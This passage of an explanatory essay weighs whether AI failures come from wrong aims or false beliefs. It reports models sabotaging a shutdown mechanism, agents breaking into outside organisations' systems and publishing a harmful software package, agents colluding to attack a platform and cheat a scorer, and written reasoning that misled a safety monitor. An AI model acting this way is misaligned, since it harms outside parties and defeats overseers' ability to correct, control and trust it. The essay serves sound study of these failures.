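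Gorman and Armstrong conclude that machines should learn values directly, rather than learn people's biases and then deduce their values from behaviour. Shah and colleagues' program with known rewards learns the planner first, which is what Gorman and Armstrong warn against. This is harmless in a simulated maze, but might not be in a system that millions of people use while it is still learning.

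In the simulation, however, the order of learning affected only how much harm the systems did early on. A system with a different goal was what helped users in the long run. Gorman and Armstrong worry that a machine may become powerful before its developers have finished correcting its goal, in which case the early period could matter most. Their advice is hard to follow because, as they acknowledge, people often don't say what they really want, and behaviour reveals people's values only to an observer who can allow for mistakes.

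### Values that no choice has revealed

Even a machine that correctly interpreted everything a person did would learn only some of their values. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never done anything that shows it. He calls this the value generalization problem. It becomes more serious as machines grow more capable, because they can then create situations nobody has faced before.

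People solve this problem for one another all the time. De Font-Reaulx is confident that the French president's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as staying healthy. He proposes that machines should do the same, and calculate the value of an outcome $o$ from the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

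$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is how much the person values $o$ for its own sake. $\mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$ is how much $o$ changes the expected value of a further outcome $x_i$, according to the person's beliefs. His example is a woman named Miriam who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to her, not having it is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine reduces her risk from 20% to 8%. Being vaccinated is then worth −0.8 − (−2) = 1.2 to her, even if she doesn't value it for its own sake.

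De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning, as researchers usually practise it, could miss the reasons for a person's choices. An algorithm that observes Miriam getting vaccinated may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding and learn nothing about her attitude to flu. It might then offer her a second, useless vaccine. If it inferred why she wanted the first one, it could predict that she would also like clean air in her office.

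Software that correctly inferred the town official's concern for the residents could predict what she would think of a landslide, even if none had happened in her time. But if it had misread her refusal of the flood wall as indifference to the residents, it would wrongly predict that she would be indifferent to the landslide too.

False beliefs make the method harder to use. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it hardly affects their health. He leaves open whether a machine should help this person smoke or act on what they would want if they knew the facts. To do the second, the machine must first decide that the belief is mistaken and that the person cares more about health than about cigarettes.

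## When an AI system causes harm, were its aims or its judgement at fault?

Suppose the town's new software leaves flood protection out of every draft budget. The engineers now have to ask whether its aims or its judgement are at fault, as the neighbours asked about the official. They are better placed to answer than the neighbours were, because they can run the software again from the same starting point, change a line of its instructions, read any reasoning it writes out and take measurements inside it. AI companies have used all these kinds of evidence to explain real failures.

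### Skilled pursuit of the wrong aim

Developers reward a system for what it does in training, where different aims can lead to the same behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an aim its developers didn't intend. In 2022 the computer scientist Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an early example from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided the obstacles skilfully, so the fault was in its aim rather than its ability.

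The agent's skill suggests that it wasn't clumsy, but it could still have had a false belief. An agent that wanted coins and had learned to expect them at the right-hand end would also run there, at least until it recognised a coin somewhere else. Whether the fault is in the agent's aims or its beliefs may hardly matter for a small game-playing network, since training with the coin in varied places could correct either. It matters more for a system already in use, because its operators need to know whether better information would be enough to correct its behaviour.

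### Steady errors and scattered ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong aim or by behaving in ways that serve no aim at all. They usually gave a system the same task at least 30 times, then split its error into a part that stayed the same and a part that varied:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

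Bias measures how far the system's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Suppose a system writes a program that should pass ten tests, and every attempt fails exactly one. If the same test fails each time, all the error is bias and the error-incoherence is 0%. If a random test fails each time, each test fails in a tenth of the attempts. Bias then contributes 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 to the error and variance contributes 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9. Variance makes up 90% of the error, so the error-incoherence is 90%.

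The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The systems were language models from 2025: Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. As these models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error varied between attempts. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

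Larger models made fewer errors, but their remaining errors weren't always more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, errors became more consistent with model size on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The larger networks seemed to have learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep to it over many steps, which would mean that their judgement was at fault rather than their aims.

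Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of a wrong aim. But their tasks had definite right answers, and they believed the training objectives were close to what the developers wanted. They divide bias into how far the system departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what its developers intended. Greater ability should reduce the first, along with variance, but not the second. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable system may pursue it more consistently.

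A consistent error can also come from a false belief rather than different values. A model that has learned a wrong date will give the same wrong answer every time, even if it has no aim to mislead. A system that keeps failing the same test may be misreading the same sentence of its instructions. Consistency is evidence that an error isn't due to chance, but if a false belief and a different aim predict it equally well, it doesn't help us tell which is the cause.

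Inconsistent behaviour can serve a stable aim. An agent pursuing one result may try a different method each time, and will look incoherent to an observer who judges its methods instead of its results.

### Survival or a muddled instruction?

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. Each model was working through a series of maths problems when it learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently disabled the mechanism, sometimes even after it had been told to allow the shutdown. One possible explanation is that these models valued their own survival.

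In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked for a simpler explanation of Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown. The user had told the model both to finish the maths and to accept a shutdown, and it couldn't do both. Rajamanoharan and Nanda gave it clearer instructions to see whether the resistance went away. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs with each set of instructions.

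| What the user told the model beforehand | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

For the first figure, Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything the model did except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including attempts to save its answers. The other 93% of runs therefore weren't all sabotage. Sometimes the model misunderstood and did nothing because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown, so the clearer instructions also told it to keep asking for problems.

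If the model had resisted because it didn't know which instruction came first, explaining this should have ended the resistance, and it did. If it had resisted because it wanted to survive, the threat of being wiped should have made it resist more. The model complied in all 1,000 runs, so the true rate of resistance under those instructions is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with each of the two clearest sets of instructions. When the request to shut down came after the maths was finished, all three models complied every time, even under the original instructions.

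This resembles telling the official how the engineers' danger scale works, except that an instruction also gives the model an order to obey. An agent that mildly wanted to survive, and strongly wanted to obey clear orders, could produce the same table of results. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post similarly objected that a model may work out that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, and give way only because it cares more about explicit instructions. Developers can't write an instruction against every unwanted step that such reasoning might lead to. Someone replying to the commenter accepted that the model might resist a shutdown to finish its current task, but saw little evidence here of a general tendency to preserve itself.

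Neither account requires the model to value survival for its own sake. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, also describes models that resist in order to complete a task. The remaining disagreement is about how much clear instructions reduce resistance. Palisade's clarifications reduced it without eliminating it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarifications and its own in the same setting, and found its own more effective. The thirteen models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Neither a firm wish to survive nor firm obedience should depend so much on an instruction's wording and position.

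Gemini may not have believed in the threat anyway. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply under the original instructions, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Among the rarer failures after a warning, the figure was 89%. An agent that thinks it is solving a puzzle about a shutdown reveals little about how it would treat a real one. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026) warns that when a test contains conflicting instructions or similar flaws, investigators often end up explaining the flaws and learn little about the model's motives. UK AISI, in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, reports two related criticisms of such tests. Researchers find alarming behaviour by searching for it, so nobody knows how common it is elsewhere, and it often has an innocent explanation. (UK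 AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

### A convenient belief

In 2026 the opposite problem arose, when models treated real systems as pretend ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in July that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's computers. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a practice machine and find hidden text. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

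Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, which had apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. On this account the models were fools, misled by their own instructions. In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and withdrew this excuse. Anthropic now thought it had been wrong to make such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. It found two faults that it called misalignment. The models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that justified continuing, and they were reckless, meaning they were willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

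The model Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. It published a harmful package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning throughout the incident, the model generally described the internet as simulated.

#### Could it have known?

To check whether the model could tell a real system from a good imitation, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described new evidence that way after only about 1% of its actions. Otherwise, it treated the evidence as part of the simulation or didn't address whether the system was real.

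The comparison isn't quite fair, because an agent told that everything around it is simulated has some reason to discount each clue that it is real. That reason should weaken as the clues build up, but the model came to doubt the simulation less. Anthropic paused the record of the incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, it said so in about 15%.

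#### Did the belief matter?

Anthropic then edited the record and ran the model again from the moment before it adopted the plan. When the record contained stronger signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The well-meaning official's choices changed along with her belief when the town explained the danger scale to her, whereas the model's stated belief changed without a change in its choices.

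A flat statement that the target was on the public internet did have an effect. In no run did the model then publish the package by its original route, although in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do so. It therefore seems to have given some weight to harming real people, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that completing the exercise is worth 1 to the model and harming a real outsider costs it $H$. If $q$ is the chance that the outsider is real, it goes ahead when

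$$qH < 1$$

In one exchange, the model put this chance at 5% and kept preparing, so $H$ was less than 20. It stopped when it was certain, so $H$ was at least 1. An agent that considered the harm a thousand times worse than failing an exercise would have stopped at a chance of one in a thousand. On these figures, the model's values were at fault even if its belief was sincere.

The model's 5% figure may not have been sincere. When asked why it was continuing, the model called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Overall, when the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retreated to certainty 56% of the time and stopped or did less only 7% of the time. It also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told they were private, compared with 13% otherwise.

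The model's belief resembles the thrifty official's belief that engineers always exaggerate, a belief she keeps because of her values. So Anthropic could call the model misaligned without showing that it knew the truth. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

Some of the evidence supports a more innocent explanation. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were within the exercise, the model stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. The model seems to have forgotten the instruction rather than rejected it. Many of Claude's training tasks are simulations, so it may also have learned to assume it is in one when it is unsure. These explanations account better for the model's belief that it was in a simulation than for how it acted on that belief. It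 took more than a thousand actions without systematically testing whether the internet was real.

#### Two better excuses

An unreleased research model ran such tests after its practice target shut down. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, and broke into an outside system. Its judgement was also biased, since it read 31% of the evidence from this period as real, while separate copies read 66% that way. But it stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, and later admitted its bias. In another set of runs, Anthropic let it abandon the task without penalty if the exercise had broken down. It always did so within four turns of losing its target, whereas a model that wanted access to other people's computers would have had no reason to leave.

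Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part, because it could reach the company's website from the exercise and the name nearly matched that of the fictional target. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, which is consistent with an error about permission. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of runs in which it engaged with the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was harmless reading. A direct prohibition reduced the share to zero. Opus 4.7 comes closest to being a fool, though a careless one. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, it admitted every time that nobody had.

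### Agents who knew they were out of bounds

Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't claim to have permission. OpenAI had been testing them on exploiting specified flaws in programs, and many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a scientist from Redwood Research investigated the reasons in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

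An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could assign each one several motives. Of these, 97 wanted access to the program that would score their work, or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Understanding the scoring program was the main motive for about 60 of the 100.

The agents had this interest because they mistakenly thought the scorer would read their records and reject answers they had obtained improperly. They had already worked out how to calculate the answers that the test expected. No such check existed, so they could have earned perfect scores by handing in those answers. Hundreds of agents behaved consistently because they shared this false belief.

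But that belief explains only how the agents tried to cheat. If someone had corrected the belief, they would probably have left Hugging Face alone and cheated more quietly. Many wrote that the attack was outside the task, and one reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to take part. A search of the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

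These agents look more like knaves, in the sense used for the official, than Opus 4.7 does, but their aims weren't the ones an outsider would guess from a break-in. Wijk and colleagues found frequent reasoning about how to evade automated checks and very little about how to deceive people. Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to run experiments that would help the others. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they accepted requests from one another. An agent that treats a colleague's request as an instruction may be misjudging who is in charge, so its judgement may be at fault as well as its aims.

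These conclusions depend heavily on the agents' own words. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model themselves, so they couldn't correct its belief about the scorer and see what it did next. They also delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found it unreliable and too ready to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

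### How good is the extra evidence?

Repeated runs show whether an act was typical. Anthropic's research model seemed to deserve credit for leaving the real company alone, but when Anthropic restarted it at that point, it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. But an agent restarted halfway through inherits everything it has already done, and may carry on for that reason. A system might also underperform on purpose during testing, so that its failures look like a lack of ability.

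Changing the instructions or the evidence is more informative. *Model Incrimination* notes that a model's behaviour can't establish misalignment by itself, since confusion can produce the same act, and proposes forming hypotheses about the cause before testing them. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that careful changes to the prompt were by far the best way to test such hypotheses. In one case, the researchers concluded from these changes that the model DeepSeek R1 had deceived someone to stay consistent with earlier behaviour they had made up for it. But it is hard to know exactly what a change alters. For example, a line saying that a target is real supplies a fact, but it may also sound like a warning.

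Altered prompts also can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror pair. The results are therefore evidence of an honest mistake only if we assume that an agent that stops after a correction didn't want the harm.

A staged test may also fail to deceive the model. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as at least partly fake. This time the model was right, so the figures don't show what it would do to people it believed were real.

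Written reasoning can reveal a lot about an agent. OpenAI's agents discussed cheating openly in their reasoning even while they worked on falsifying the records of their actions. But reasoning can mislead an observer as easily as the agent itself. When Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors would have caught Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions without seeing its reasoning, but only about 1% with the reasoning in view, because the talk of a simulation was persuasive. The effect was reversed for the research model, where the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm it was doing. Observers therefore have more reason to trust an admission in the reasoning than an excuse.

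Asking a model about its conduct afterwards has similar problems. A commenter on *Why Did My Model Do That?* highlighted a result about Kimi K2 Thinking, which had read a file containing a secret number. The model called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked about it as a continuation of its own work, but never when the same record was presented as someone else's. The commenter doubted that the model was lying, and thought the idea of a fixed motive was becoming hard to maintain. The case of Joe, who wanted cake or fruit depending on the display, raised the same doubt about whether people have fixed motives.

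Researchers can examine a model's internal activity without relying on what the model says. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into English, and applied it to 234 actions in which Mythos 5 had explicitly called its surroundings simulated. In 44 of them, the translation suggested that the surroundings were real. In other tests, the tool described some answers as building a justification for continuing. However, the tool can generate false descriptions, and it might well describe a model that is writing an argument for continuing in this way whether or not the model believes the argument. Anthropic considered these results only weak evidence that the model's words didn't match its internal state.

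Researchers rarely know a model's true motive, so *Why Did My Model Do That?* recommends looking for agreement between methods that are unlikely to share the same errors. Anthropic's case against Mythos 5 is fairly strong by this standard. The model's behaviour after the edits, its contradictory answers and the judgements of its separate copies all support the same conclusion, and only some of this evidence depends on the model's account of itself.

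Developers can sometimes reduce a fault before they know its cause. Anthropic trained another version of Mythos 5 on a wider range of exercises meant to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model for giving up. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The lower score doesn't show whether this version cared more about outsiders, cared less about finishing, or weighed evidence better.
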